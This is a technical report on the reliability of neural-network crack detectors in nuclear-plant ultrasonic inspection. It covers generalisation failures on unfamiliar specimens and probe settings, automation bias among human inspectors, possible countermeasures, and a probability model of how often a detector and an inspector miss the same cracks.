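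A qualification trial can show whether a detector is close to missing cracks. ENIQ suggests including some flaws smaller than those the detector has to find. If it finds most of these, it probably has some margin for weaker signals. If it finds every flaw of the required size but none that are slightly smaller, a modest loss of signal strength in the plant could make it miss cracks.

Some detectors apply a threshold after the network has flagged a flaw, such as the 0.09 mm depth limit that Hammad and colleagues used for fuel channels. Analysts would record a flaw 0.105 mm deep, but the software removes the flag if it measures the depth as 0.085 mm. Retraining the network would not help, because the network had already detected the flaw.

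Even when a detector finds a crack, its output can also mislead the inspector. A detector that merges nearby responses may list two cracks as one, so the inspector might assess one and overlook the other. If the detector marks the wrong place, the inspector may examine sound metal and dismiss the detection as a false alarm. In Elen and colleagues' example, Box gave one of its six indications a size of zero in every direction, and they rejected that indication.

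They also found the location information too limited to measure how well Box's boxes overlapped the real flaws. Instead, a Level III inspector compared each indication with the known positions of the flaws. This is a sensible way to score the detector, but an inspector in a plant has no record of flaw positions to help connect a poorly placed box with a crack.

### The network that found 0 of 128

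The cross-specimen tests show more clearly what happens with unfamiliar data. In these tests, the two laboratories used their own network, based on the 2019 design by Virkkunen and colleagues. They trained it on one specimen and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising one piece of metal.

The training specimen, plate A, was a 73 mm thick stainless steel plate with four saw cuts that reached 30% of the way through. Sun and colleagues published the first results, obtained with a shear-wave probe, in 2023. Elen and colleagues presented further results in 2025, apparently obtained from phased-array data for at least the test on specimen C.

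| Test specimen | Flaws, with depth as a share of the wall | Flawed / sound images flagged, 2023 | Flawed / sound images flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate B | Four saw cuts (29%) | 83% / 5% | Not reported |
| Pipe section C | Three thermal fatigue cracks (13% to 66%) | 31% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Pipe D | Three thermal fatigue cracks (15% to 64%), four saw cuts (8% to 28%) | 89% / 14% | 97% / 0% |

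In the 2025 test on pipe section C, the network flagged none of the 480 images, although 128 of them showed cracks. Its accuracy was still 73%, the same as for a program that always reports no crack, because the other 352 images had none.

Training on saw cuts and testing on cracks does not fully explain the poor results on C. Pipe D also contained thermal fatigue cracks, and in 2023 the network flagged 83% to 100% of the images of each crack. Wall thickness is not an obvious cause either, because C and D were both about 35 to 39 mm thick, roughly half as thick as the training plate.

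Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the cracks in C being relatively small and on the far side of the weld from the probe. The position of the cracks is a convincing explanation, since the weld would weaken and distort the signals. Their size cannot explain the pattern in C, because the network flagged the largest crack least often. That crack was 70 mm long and extended 66% of the way through the wall, yet the network flagged it in only 16% of its images, compared with 54% for the smallest crack. Size may still matter in general, since the network did worst on the shallowest saw cut in D.

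These percentages are shares of images, and each crack appears in many images. In the 2023 test, the network flagged at least some images of all three cracks in C, so an inspector who followed up the flags might have found them all. With the 2025 result, the inspector would have had no flags to follow up. It is less clear whether the inspector could have seen the cracks without the network. Sun and colleagues suggest that people may also struggle with such data, in which case the misses are partly due to the scan, not only the training.

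The published counts also apply to a single threshold. The cracked images in the 2025 test might have scored just below it and the uncracked images much lower, in which case a lower threshold would have detected the cracks with few false calls. Alternatively, both groups might have had similar scores near zero, and no threshold would have separated them well. A curve of detections against false calls at different thresholds would show which was the case.

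In 2023, after training on saw cuts from two plates, A and B, the network flagged 95% of the cracked images in C, up from 31% with one plate. But it also flagged 50% of the sound images, so its accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. The second plate doubled the amount of data but added little variety, because its flaws were nearly the same size as the first plate's and lay in similar positions.

Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025) reach a more encouraging conclusion in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*. They too trained models on one of four weld specimens and tested them on the other three, with about 500 labelled samples for each round of training. They extracted a few measurements of how the echo changes as the probe moves across the metal, rather than giving a network whole images, and selected the best model automatically. They report good results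 on the unfamiliar specimens. Models trained on little data can therefore work on new specimens, though their aim was to make a model work across specimens within one inspection procedure.

### Saw cuts, real cracks and virtual flaws

Saw cuts are simpler than real cracks, but Sun and colleagues' results don't support the idea that a network trained on cracks does better in plants than one trained on saw cuts, at least for the small data sets they used.

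When they trained the network on the three cracks in C, it flagged all the flawed images in plate B, but also 99% of the sound ones. On pipe D it flagged nothing, although D contained the same type of crack. When they then trained it on the three cracks in D, it flagged 92% of the images of saw cuts in that pipe, but only 2% of those in plate A and 20% of those in plate B. It had probably learned features of the pipe as well as the cracks. Sun and colleagues conclude that testers should not divide one specimen between training and test data, because the result can look much better than it would on another component.

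The comparison is not entirely fair, because each plate supplied 406 flawed images, whereas the cracks in C supplied 138 and those in D only 80. More images from more cracks might have prevented the overfitting. Adding variety did help when Sun and colleagues trained a network on the cracks in C and then retrained it on the saw cuts in D. The retraining cut the share of sound images in plate A that the network flagged from 67% to 9%, while the share of flawed images it flagged stayed about the same, at 89%.

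Some kinds of flaw appear in the training data only as virtual flaws, such as the circumferential flaws in EPRI's data from reactor lids. Virkkunen and colleagues argue that a virtual flaw is guaranteed to be representative because its signal comes from a real flaw. This is true of the recorded flaw but not necessarily of altered copies of it, so a detector might find every copy and still miss real cracks of the same size or direction.

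More virtual flaws of the same kind cannot test for this, because they would share any error in how the developers made them. The test needs real flaws of that type in a mock-up whose recordings were not used in training. ENIQ's guidance suggests treating flaw types that were scarce in the training data as worst cases for a detector, along with flaws that are hard to detect for physical reasons. A large circumferential crack that is easy for an inspector to find could therefore be among the hardest for the detector.

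### Unfamiliar probes, angles and settings

The same flaw can look completely different with another probe, so a network trained on images from one probe can miss it. Sun and colleagues trained the network with a shear-wave probe, which makes the metal vibrate across the wave's direction of travel, and tested it with a longitudinal-wave probe, which makes the metal vibrate along that direction. The new images were noisier and contained extra echoes, because some of the sound changed from one type of wave to the other. The network flagged only 35% of the flawed images from the plate used in training and none of those from the other three specimens.

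Changing the beam angle had equally large effects. All results in the next table come from the same four saw cuts in plate A, measured with the same type of probe.

| Training angle | Tested at 45°: flawed / sound images flagged | Tested at 60° | Tested at 70° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | Not tested | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 60° | 99% / 84% | Not tested | 2% / 0% |
| 70° | 80% / 4% | 100% / 97% | Not tested |

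The network trained at 45 degrees could not detect the flaws at 60 degrees. The one trained at 60 degrees flagged nearly everything at 45, including most of the sound metal. Only training at 70 degrees and testing at 45 gave a useful result, and Sun and colleagues could not explain why. A qualified inspection procedure would normally fix the probe and angles, which should prevent such mismatches. But inspectors do sometimes use the wrong probe, as probably happened at North Anna.

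Amplification can matter just as much. The laboratories scanned at different gains, the settings that control how strongly the equipment amplifies an echo. An echo recorded at 28 decibels appears about a quarter as strong as the same echo at 40 decibels. The team normally corrected for this by scaling all the images to 40 decibels. When they skipped the correction on the test images, the network flagged 28% of the plate B images that contained flaws, down from 83%. When they corrected the gain but did not crop the test images, it flagged none.

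Networks trained on stainless steel welds also did badly on dissimilar metal welds. On one such specimen, the network trained on plate A flagged 7% of the flawed images and had an accuracy of 85%. Since 712 of the specimen's 804 images were sound, a program that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 89%. A network trained on pipe D flagged 39% of the flawed images from this specimen but found no flaws in a second one. Box did far better on dissimilar metal welds, but it had been trained on them.

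Developers can prepare a network for some of this variation by altering its training images, a technique called data augmentation. Elen and colleagues shifted images sideways, changed their gain, added two kinds of noise and filtered them. They then measured how often an anomaly detector ranked an image with a flaw above one without, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores apparently ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98 without augmentation and from 0.97 to 0.999 with it.

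If that reading is right, the improvement is large. Augmentation will probably help most with changes developers can imitate, such as a weaker echo or more background noise. Shifting and filtering shear-wave images will not reproduce the extra echoes from a longitudinal probe or the shape of a crack that nobody has recorded.

### Does a rising false-call rate give early warning?

ENIQ treats a rising false-call rate as an early warning because inspectors can notice extra false calls but not missed cracks. Suppose a scan has 10,000 windows, one of which contains a crack. If unfamiliar data raise the false-call rate from 2% to 4%, the inspector sees about 200 extra flags and starts to investigate. If the same data also lower the chance of flagging the crack from 95% to 50%, the inspector cannot notice the drop, because he does not know the crack is there.

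The argument depends on unfamiliar data causing both more missed cracks and more false calls. This happens if the data make sound metal look more like a crack. But the data can also make everything look more like sound metal. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a crack would normally score 0.8 and a harmless scratch 0.6. If a weak recording halves every score, the crack falls to 0.4 and the scratch to 0.3. Both are now below the threshold, so the detector misses the crack and no longer makes a false call on the scratch.

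The 2025 test on pipe section C was a silent failure of this kind, and it was not unusual. Sun and colleagues report 38 results for networks tested on specimens, flaws, probes, angles or image settings not used in their training. Grouping these results by the share of flawed images flagged shows how false calls varied with that share.

| Flawed images flagged | Number of tests | Sound images flagged |
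|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None in all 10 tests |
| 2% to 40% | 15 | 2% or less in 11 tests, 8% to 10% in three, 39% in one |
| 80% or more | 13 | 4% to 99% |

In 25 of the 38 tests, the network flagged no more than 40% of the flawed images. An alarm for false-flag rates above 10% would have caught only one of these failures, and it would also have gone off in 10 of the 13 tests where the network flagged at least 80% of the flawed images. In these tests, poor detection was more common when the false-flag rate was low than when it was high.

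The tally doesn't show how often detectors would fail in plants, because the networks had learned from very little data, many of the tests used the same specimens, and some of the changes were more drastic than a qualified procedure would allow. ENIQ's expectation was also about detectors that had already passed a demanding development process. EPRI's 2022 test on old data from a reactor lid supports that expectation, since an unfamiliar set-up raised the flag rate to 13% but the detector still flagged every flaw.

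A rising false-call rate is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but a low or steady rate is no evidence that the detector is still finding cracks. A plant has an incentive to welcome fewer flags because they shorten the review, and an inspector can't easily tell whether the detector has improved or has started missing cracks.

### Other warnings

The simplest improvement is to investigate an unexpected fall in the number of flags as well as a rise. In EPRI's 2022 field trial, more than half of the flags came from strong signals at the edge of the weld or from marks on the tube. These harmless flags have some value because they show that the detector is still responding. If several penetrations in a row produced no flags, an analyst would have reason to look at the raw data. Retraining a detector to ignore such signals saves time but removes part of this check. The check is also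 limited, because a detector that still responds to strong weld-edge signals might miss a faint crack tip.

Before the detector scores the data, software can also compare the probe type, beam angle and gain with the settings used in training, and confirm that it has prepared the images in the same way. In Sun and colleagues' report, these checks would have prevented seven of the ten tests in which the network found nothing. An eighth applied a network trained on stainless steel to a dissimilar metal weld, which a simple rule could forbid. The other two involved C and D, both stainless steel pipe specimens scanned with the same probe at the same angle, so checking the settings would have given no warning.

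Such cases require comparing the images themselves. Elen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers that capture most of the variation, so that images with similar features appear close together on a graph. If a plant's data fall well outside the training data, the detector is processing images unlike those it was trained on. A weakness of this method is that a small crack may barely affect the numbers, which mostly describe the weld. Estimates of the detector's uncertainty could also identify some of these cases.

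A more direct test is to insert virtual flaws into a copy of the plant's own data and see whether the detector flags them. This could reveal that local background noise hides signals the detector would normally catch. The test would work less well for a fault in the scan itself. If a probe sends sound at 30 degrees instead of 40, real cracks return weaker or different echoes. A virtual flaw copied from an older recording would still look as it did at 40 degrees, so the detector could find every inserted flaw but miss real cracks.

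Real reflectors avoid that problem because the probe has to detect them under that day's conditions. A crew can scan a reference block with known flaws before and after the inspection and run the detector on those scans. Many components also contain harmless indications that inspectors recorded in earlier outages. If the detector flagged an old weld repair last time and does not flag it now, either the scan or the software has changed.

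Inspectors could also read a random sample of the unflagged data. This is a good way to find common problems, such as poor contact or a harmless signal that has changed since the last outage, but a poor way to find a single missed crack. If a lid contains one unflagged crack and an inspector reads a random 5% of the unflagged data, there is a 95% chance that the crack is not in the sample.

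## How does a detector change what the inspector sees and decides?

An inspector who has the whole recording can often find a crack that the detector missed. Whether he does depends on where he looks and how much he trusts the software. Psychologists have studied this problem in aviation, radiology and airport security, and Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, tested it on trainee inspectors. People using automated aids can err by accepting wrong results or by rejecting correct ones.

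### Why people check less

A flag is meant to draw the inspector's attention, but it leaves less attention for the rest of the image. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) cites eye-tracking research in which people looked mainly at the areas an aid had marked.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output without checking it enough. A person may overlook a problem because the aid did not report it, or may agree with a wrong report. In a simulated flight task that Bertović reviews, people with an aid had a detection rate of 59%, compared with 97% for people without one. In a study of mammograms, detection software left some cancers unmarked or marked them in the wrong place. Experienced readers who used the software found fewer of these cancers than readers who worked without it.

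A more reliable aid can make people check less, because a long run of correct results gives them little reason to keep looking. In one study, people noticed fewer failures as the aid's reliability rose from 35% to 95%. Another found that people relied too much on an aid whether it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. At Ringhals, the analysts read all the data at first and relied on the flags only after several days without an apparent miss.

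People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and a good detector makes cracks extremely rare in the unflagged data. Suppose one of the 10,000 windows in a scan is cracked, and the detector flags 200 windows, with a 95% chance that the cracked one is among them. The average rate of cracked windows is 1 in 10,000 for the whole scan but about 1 in 200,000 for the unflagged windows, so an inspector who reads them has good reason to expect no crack.

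The opposite error, distrusting a correct aid, usually occurs after people have seen the aid fail or raise many false alarms. In studies of military target detection, 55% to 84% of participants underused an aid that would have helped them. Inspectors may come to distrust a crack detector because most of its flags mark harmless features. An inspector who has dismissed a hundred weld-edge signals may dismiss the next one too quickly.

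These effects may be weaker in qualified inspectors than in typical laboratory participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested online workers, or gave experts a task outside their normal work. The three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. However, Bertović cites research in which more experienced professional pilots were less likely to notice what the automation had missed.

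### Seventy trainees and seven planted errors

Bertović's experiment grew out of a risk analysis described in *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT* (Bertović, 2018). Experts in Sweden and Finland considered how inspections of canisters for spent nuclear fuel might fail, and identified 90 possible failures in evaluating the data. The causes they listed included too much trust in automation, reduced attention, and confirmation bias (the tendency to see what one expects). Yet they rated the eddy current method as less risky than the others because they believed it was reliable, and software already helped people read its data.

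The experiment imitated that software. Seventy trainees in non-destructive testing, none of whom had evaluated such data before, had half an hour of training and then received seven eddy current images of welds containing 36 indications from real defects. Each image came with a report, supposedly produced by an automated aid, that listed the indications and their sizes. Bertović had prepared the reports and planted seven errors in them. The trainees had to check every entry and look for anything the aid had left out. Half read that the aid was almost always correct, and the other half that it was not always correct.

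Bertović excluded two trainees who had apparently misunderstood the task, and analysed the other 68.

| Content of the aid's reports | Number | Average error by the trainees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indications left out | 3 | 1.75 not noticed | 58% |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 0.97 accepted | 49% |
| False alarms | 2 | 1.07 accepted | 54% |
| Indications correctly reported | 31 | About 0.3 removed | 1% |
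| Sizes correctly reported | 31 | About 3 changed | 11% |

The trainees accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, or 54%, although Bertović's text describes this as "almost half". Every trainee accepted at least one. Wrong rejections were less frequent per entry, but 71% of trainees changed at least one correct size, and 15% removed at least one real indication.

Overall, the trainees raised the share of indications found from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. For crack detection, the gain matters more, but a wrong size can lead a plant to accept a crack that it should repair.

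The experiment cannot show how much of this was automation bias, because nobody did the same task without the aid. A trainee who missed an indication that the report left out might have trusted the report, or might have missed it anyway. In another of Bertović's experiments, people with similar backgrounds looked at ultrasonic images without a report and missed about 1 of 37 indications, whereas the trainees with the faulty aid missed about 2 of 36. This is consistent with some automation bias, but the comparison is rough because the images and the inspection method were different.

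### What predicted the errors

The best predictor of whether trainees accepted the aid's errors was how much they checked. Bertović had usable screen recordings of 44 trainees. Only 57% zoomed in on all the indications and only 39% measured them all, though the instructions required both. Trainees who overlooked two or three of the missing indications zoomed in much less often, and measured less often, than those who overlooked one or none.

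Trainees who accepted more of the aid's false alarms and wrong sizes also zoomed in less, but they measured about as often as the others. Some of them probably had the evidence on the screen and either failed to take it in or preferred the aid's answer. Requiring inspectors to open and measure every indication would not prevent that.

Trainees who described themselves in a questionnaire as less willing to take risks accepted an average of 2.4 of the four wrong sizes and false alarms, compared with 1.7 for the rest. There was no such difference for missing indications. Bertović suggests encouraging inspectors to speak up when something looks inconsistent. The questionnaire was not reliable enough to justify choosing inspectors by their scores.

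Trainees who found their first error early accepted an average of 2.9 errors in total, compared with 4.1 for those who found it later. Bertović attributes this to an early failure reducing trust in the aid. But people who are good at finding errors tend to find their first one sooner, so the difference partly reflects skill. The images were shown in random order, so a fairer comparison would have been between trainees who were shown an error early and those who were shown one late.

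What the trainees had read about the aid's reliability did not affect how they rated it afterwards, so Bertović did not compare the two groups' errors any further. She also found no good predictor of trainees wrongly rejecting the aid's entries. Those who thought they had outperformed the aid were no more likely to do so. Trainees probably altered many of the sizes because they were confused about the measuring rule or the spreadsheet, so the experiment is weak evidence that they distrusted the aid.

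Qualified inspectors would probably find more of the planted errors than these trainees did, since they know the data and sign their reports. But they might also check less, because a detector in a plant could go through whole outages without a visible failure. The aid in the experiment was wrong on 18% of the task, and every trainee met an error within the first ten indications. The 54% figure is therefore a poor estimate for nuclear inspectors and could be too high or too low. The link between skipped checks and overlooked indications is more likely to apply to them, because it depends less on the trainees' skill.

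### When the other checker is a person

A second inspector can cause similar problems. People tend to make less effort when others share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. The first inspector may relax because someone else will check his work, while the second may assume that a competent colleague has already found everything. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find indications that another inspector had missed.

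Bertović tested both roles, and people did not reduce their effort in either. Those who believed that somebody would repeat their work found and measured indications as well as when they worked alone. However, the same people took part in both conditions and may have treated the two tasks alike.

For the second role, 55 people, mostly trainees, checked reports that they thought another inspector had written. The reports covered 20 ultrasonic images with 37 indications and contained 13 errors: three missing indications, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Participants who were told that the inspector had years of experience were no more willing to accept his errors than the others were. Both groups found more indications than the reports listed and left fewer false alarms, but they made as many sizing errors as the reports contained.

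The result is less reassuring than it sounds because about a third of the supposed inspector's work was wrong. Only five participants rated his performance above their own. Participants apparently saw that he was unreliable and worked harder to make up for it, which psychologists call social compensation. They would not see such clear signs of unreliability in an experienced colleague who makes one mistake in a hundred. Other researchers have found loafing when people believed they were working in parallel with a partner.

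Bertović advises keeping the second inspector from knowing what the first one found, making each person's work identifiable, and giving them feedback on it. A detector makes it harder to keep the two inspectors independent. If both see the same flags, they will tend to study the same places and neglect the same data, even if they never speak to each other.

### Airport screeners and misleading flags

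In the mammography study, the aid marked the wrong place for a cancer. Huegli and colleagues examined a related problem at airports, where software marks possible explosives in X-ray images of bags but screeners must also look for guns and knives. They report 115 professional screeners in the paper's highlights but 112 in the abstract. They analysed 99 after excluding people with very low detection rates or incomplete tests.

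Each screener judged 534 images and had up to 15 seconds for each. In every group, the simulated software marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms, but the groups differed in where the false alarms appeared. In one group, they all fell on bags with no prohibited item. In another, they all fell on bags that contained a gun or a knife outside the marked area, so the alarm drew attention away from the weapon. A third group had half of each.

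Screeners' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in the two groups with misleading alarms. In the group where every wrong alarm was misleading, only half of the knife images had a misleading alarm. If all the extra misses occurred on those images, the miss rate on them rose by about 16 points. The effect was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise. Screeners may have missed more weapons because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm.

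Similarly, a detector might flag a harmless echo from the edge of a weld when there is a faint crack a few millimetres away. The inspector could correctly identify the echo as harmless and move on, missing the crack even though the detector had directed him to the right part of the component.

In the same experiment, the screeners recognised many of the wrong alarms and found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the software had marked only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found between 60% and 72% of the 16 bombs that the software missed. So trained professionals who look at every image can find many of the targets that an aid misses, at least when they know those targets well.

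These screeners resemble nuclear inspectors more closely than Bertović's trainees do, because they were certified and doing their own job. But 24% of their images contained a prohibited item, whereas a reactor lid may have no cracks. Huegli and colleagues expect misleading alarms to do more harm when targets are rarer. However, inspectors have far more than 15 seconds and can compare several views. The effect probably carries over to inspectors working with a detector's flags, but its size does not. The high rate at which screeners caught the detector's misses applies only where inspectors read all the data, not where the detector prescreens it.

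### The case that a detector helps the inspector

Supporters of detectors argue that monotony already causes inspectors to miss cracks. EPRI Journal describes the basic idea as using AI to focus human expertise. An inspector who no longer spends hours on undamaged metal should have more patience for a doubtful signal.

According to Sanquist and colleagues, the equipment and procedures could have detected the flaws that inspectors missed in reactor components over the past two decades. Time pressure, poor communication and errors in analysing the data now often contribute more to misses than technology does. Elen and colleagues warn of a possible shortage of certified analysts, which could make long shifts harder to avoid.

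A detector can also help inspectors recognise changes if they first look at what it flagged during the last outage, as EPRI suggests. This would help with one of the weaknesses at Palisades, where analysts never saw how much the crack's signal had grown. It works only if the detector flagged the earlier, fainter signal.

Nobody has shown, however, that inspectors make better judgements when a detector shortens their work. EPRI claims that the technology improves reliability as well as saving time, but in the 2022 field trial the results only matched the vendor's. The remaining work may also be monotonous, since it consists largely of dismissing harmless flags. Inspectors who rarely read unflagged data could become worse at reading it. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (Bertović, 2025) lists such loss of skill among the main challenges of AI in inspection.

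Reduced fatigue is still a plausible benefit, and probably a large one for signals that the detector flags, but it doesn't help an inspector find an unflagged crack if they never look at that signal.

### What nobody has measured

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often qualified nuclear inspectors catch cracks that a detector missed. The qualification at Ringhals could not measure this, because the detector had to flag every flaw before the analysts took their part of the test. The American tests of Box, which Elen also presented in 2025, could not measure it either, because the inspector who checked Box's output knew where the flaws were.

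Research on related problems is growing. Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, studied ways of combining people and software, but for carbon-fibre composites. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) proposes, as further work, using simulated images to evaluate both a screening algorithm and the inspectors who use it.

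Researchers could use existing technology to test directly how a detector affects inspectors' decisions. They could collect recordings in which a detector had missed real flaws, mix them with recordings of unflawed material, and give them to qualified inspectors. Some inspectors would work without the detector, some would see its flags but have to review all the data, and some could choose to review only the flags. The main difficulties would be finding enough missed flaws and enough available inspectors.

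### Countermeasures and their costs

The most direct way to protect an inspector's judgement is to have him read the data before he sees any flags. The mammography study supports this, since readers working without the software found more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers using it did. But reading all the data unaided first would give up almost all the time the detector saves. A plant could instead choose ten of a lid's 78 penetrations at random for an unaided first reading, which would take about 15 hours. This would keep inspectors in practice and show where their findings differ from the detector's, but it would not protect their judgement on the other 68 penetrations. The inspector should also be required to record his findings before the flags appear, or he may quietly drop a doubtful one that the detector did not mark.

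Planting artificial flaws in the data makes targets less rare and shows inspectors how well they are doing. Airports already do this by projecting stored images of weapons into images of real bags and running covert tests, which raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues tried virtual flaws in ultrasonic data on nine people in an advanced inspector course (*Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, 2017). All nine practised on images with and without flaws, but only one group saw after each image what they had found, missed or wrongly reported. By the end of the week, that group had improved significantly, apart from one person who found more small flaws but still missed some large ones.

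This evidence is promising but very weak. Only eight people's results counted, because one participant made 1,290 false calls. The people with feedback completed three or four full exercises each, while most of the others completed one, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. All the virtual flaws came from three cracks, and the lead author works for Trueflaw, the software's developer.

If the detector flagged every flaw planted in a nuclear plant's inspection data, inspectors would only practise agreeing with it. Some planted flaws would have to be in data without flags, and inspectors would have to read those data. The plant would also need a reliable way to remove every planted flaw from the official record, and analysts would spend time on each one during the outage.

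Reading a random sample of the unflagged data is easier to organise. It is unlikely to catch a single missed crack, but it could keep inspectors used to reading data without flags. A 5% sample of the unflagged data from the same lid would take nearly six hours at the conventional rate, slightly longer than reviewing all the flags took in EPRI's trial. None of the experiments described here tested whether this keeps inspectors alert. If the samples never contain a flaw, inspectors may even come to assume that unflagged data are always sound. With planted flaws, the sample would test the inspector as well as the detector.

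Training seems to work better when inspectors experience a detector's errors than when they are only warned about them. Bertović cites studies in which telling people that an aid could fail did not reduce automation bias enough, whereas people who experienced failures during training checked more afterwards. Explaining why the aid fails can also help them decide when to trust it. Inspectors might therefore practise on cracks beyond a weld or on recordings made with the wrong settings, where a detector can fail without raising extra false alarms.

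But training does not remove the problem. The airport screeners knew about misleading alarms in advance and practiced on 66 images with feedback, yet those alarms still led them to miss knives. A plant would also have to find realistic examples of detector errors to train with, which is hard because a well-tested detector will have few known misses. If the training shows inspectors many more errors than they will meet in practice, they may come to distrust correct flags.

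Rotation addresses fatigue more than trust. European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. Breaks this frequent suit images that can be reviewed quickly better than conventional ultrasonic analysis, where PNNL recommends completing an interpretation without interruption. A detector makes it easier to take frequent breaks without interrupting an interpretation, since an inspector who needs 4 minutes for each penetration could finish five and then stop. But the evidence that rotation would help inspectors find cracks a detector misses is indirect, and rotating staff frequently would require more qualified analysts when the industry may already have too few.

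## How much does a human check add to the chance of finding a crack?

An inspector who works with a detector can find a crack in two ways. Either the detector flags it and he agrees, or the detector misses it and he finds it himself. Adding the two chances gives

P(found) = m·h₁ + (1 − m)·h₀

Here m is the chance that the detector flags a crack, h₁ is the chance that the inspector upholds a correct flag, and h₀ is the chance that the inspector finds a crack the detector missed. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses the same formula, written in terms of misses, for radiologists who read mammograms with the help of software.

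### The basic calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the detector flags 95% of cracks, the inspector confirms 97% of correct flags, and he would find 90% of cracks without the detector.

| Arrangement | h₀ | P(found) | Expected misses per 1,000 cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | – | 0.9000 | 100 |
| Prescreening, where he reads only the flags | 0 | 0.9215 | 78.5 |
| He reads everything, and unflagged cracks are no harder for him than others | 0.9 | 0.9665 | 33.5 |
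| He reads everything, but unflagged cracks are also hard for people | 0.4 | 0.9415 | 58.5 |
| The same, and he also checks unflagged data less carefully | 0.2 | 0.9315 | 68.5 |

With these figures, prescreening is slightly better than the inspector alone, but only if m is above 0.90 / 0.97, or about 0.928. The 92.5% that Elen and colleagues measured for the April 2025 version of Box would fall just short, although the uncertainty in that figure extends well above and below the threshold. The required m rises quickly as h₁ falls. If the inspector upholds 92% of correct flags, m has to exceed 0.978, and if he upholds fewer than 90%, even a perfect detector would leave the plant worse off than with the inspector alone.

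The requirement is much lower for cracks that people often miss. Teams in the PARENT trials found about half of the circumferential cracks that reached a fifth of the way through the wall. For such cracks, prescreening would need an m of only about 0.53, though they may also be hard for a detector to find.

In prescreening, the inspector's check lowers the chance of finding a crack from 0.95, the figure for the detector's flags alone, to 0.9215, because he reviews only the flagged places and sometimes dismisses a real crack. The check is still necessary because most flags are false, and a plant cannot repair or re-examine every flagged place. An inspector who reads everything improves on 0.95 only if he finds more unflagged cracks than he wrongly dismisses flagged ones. With these figures, h₀ would have to exceed 0.95 × 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.57, which it does not do in the last two rows of the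 table.

### Why the same cracks escape both

Using 0.9 for h₀ assumes that the cracks a detector misses are typical, but they may well be harder to find than average. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cracks are hard to find. The detector misses 50 of the hard ones and none of the other 900. The inspector, working alone, misses 60 of the hard ones and 40 of the other 900. The detector then misses 5% of all the cracks and the inspector 10%, as before.

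The detector misses 50 cracks, all of them hard to find. The inspector misses 60% of these, leaving 30 that neither finds. If he missed only his usual 10%, there would be 5. His chance of finding a crack the detector missed is therefore 0.4, even though neither he nor the detector has influenced the other.

In general, if d is the detector's chance of missing a particular crack and i is the inspector's, then across all cracks

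mean(d × i) = mean(d) × mean(i) + cov(d, i)

The covariance, cov(d, i), is positive if cracks that are harder for the detector also tend to be harder for the inspector. In the example, the product of the means is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and the covariance is 0.025. Their sum is 0.03, so the detector and the inspector miss the same 30 cracks in 1,000.

This result comes from research on software. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers had hoped for independence, because two programs that each failed once in 1,000 uses would then both fail only once in a million. Systems that took a majority vote among three of the programs were still,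 on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the pattern in 1985. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, whoever writes the program, and the more the difficulty varies from input to input, the more often two programs fail together. In a small invented example that Littlewood and colleagues work through, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%. If the two failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0034%, about 1/110 as often.

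*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. If one method's difficult inputs are easier for the other, the covariance shrinks. It can become negative, and the pair then does better than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system without measuring it.

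Two inspectors with the same training resemble the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model, which are all developed the same way. An inspector and a detector are closer to the programs in Littlewood and Miller's model, which are developed by different methods, so some of their misses should differ. Fatigue and interruptions do not affect software, and a wrong gain setting may confuse a network but not a person. But the inspector and the detector may also miss some of the same cracks, because a faint echo is hard for both and developers train detectors on data that people have labelled.

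The best detector for prescreening may therefore not be the best second reader. Another detector might miss 80 of the 1,000 cracks, only 20 of them hard. The inspector alone would miss about 15 of those 80, compared with 30 of the 50 that the original detector misses. If h₁ is still 0.97 and the inspector reads everything, the chance of finding a crack is 0.958 with the new detector, up from 0.9415 with the original. In prescreening, the new detector gives a chance of only 0.892, which is lower than with no detector.

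Strigini and colleagues use an invented example of cancer detection to show that improving software on difficult cases can help more than improving it on easy ones, even when difficult cases are rarer. In the example, 90% of cancers are easy to find and 10% are difficult, and readers using the software miss 18.9% overall. If the software fails a tenth as often on the easy cancers, readers miss 18.7%. If it instead fails a tenth as often on the difficult ones, they miss 17.1%. The reduction is larger because a correct mark from the software raises a reader's chance of finding a difficult cancer from 10% to 60%, but raises the chance of finding an easy one only from 82% to 86%.

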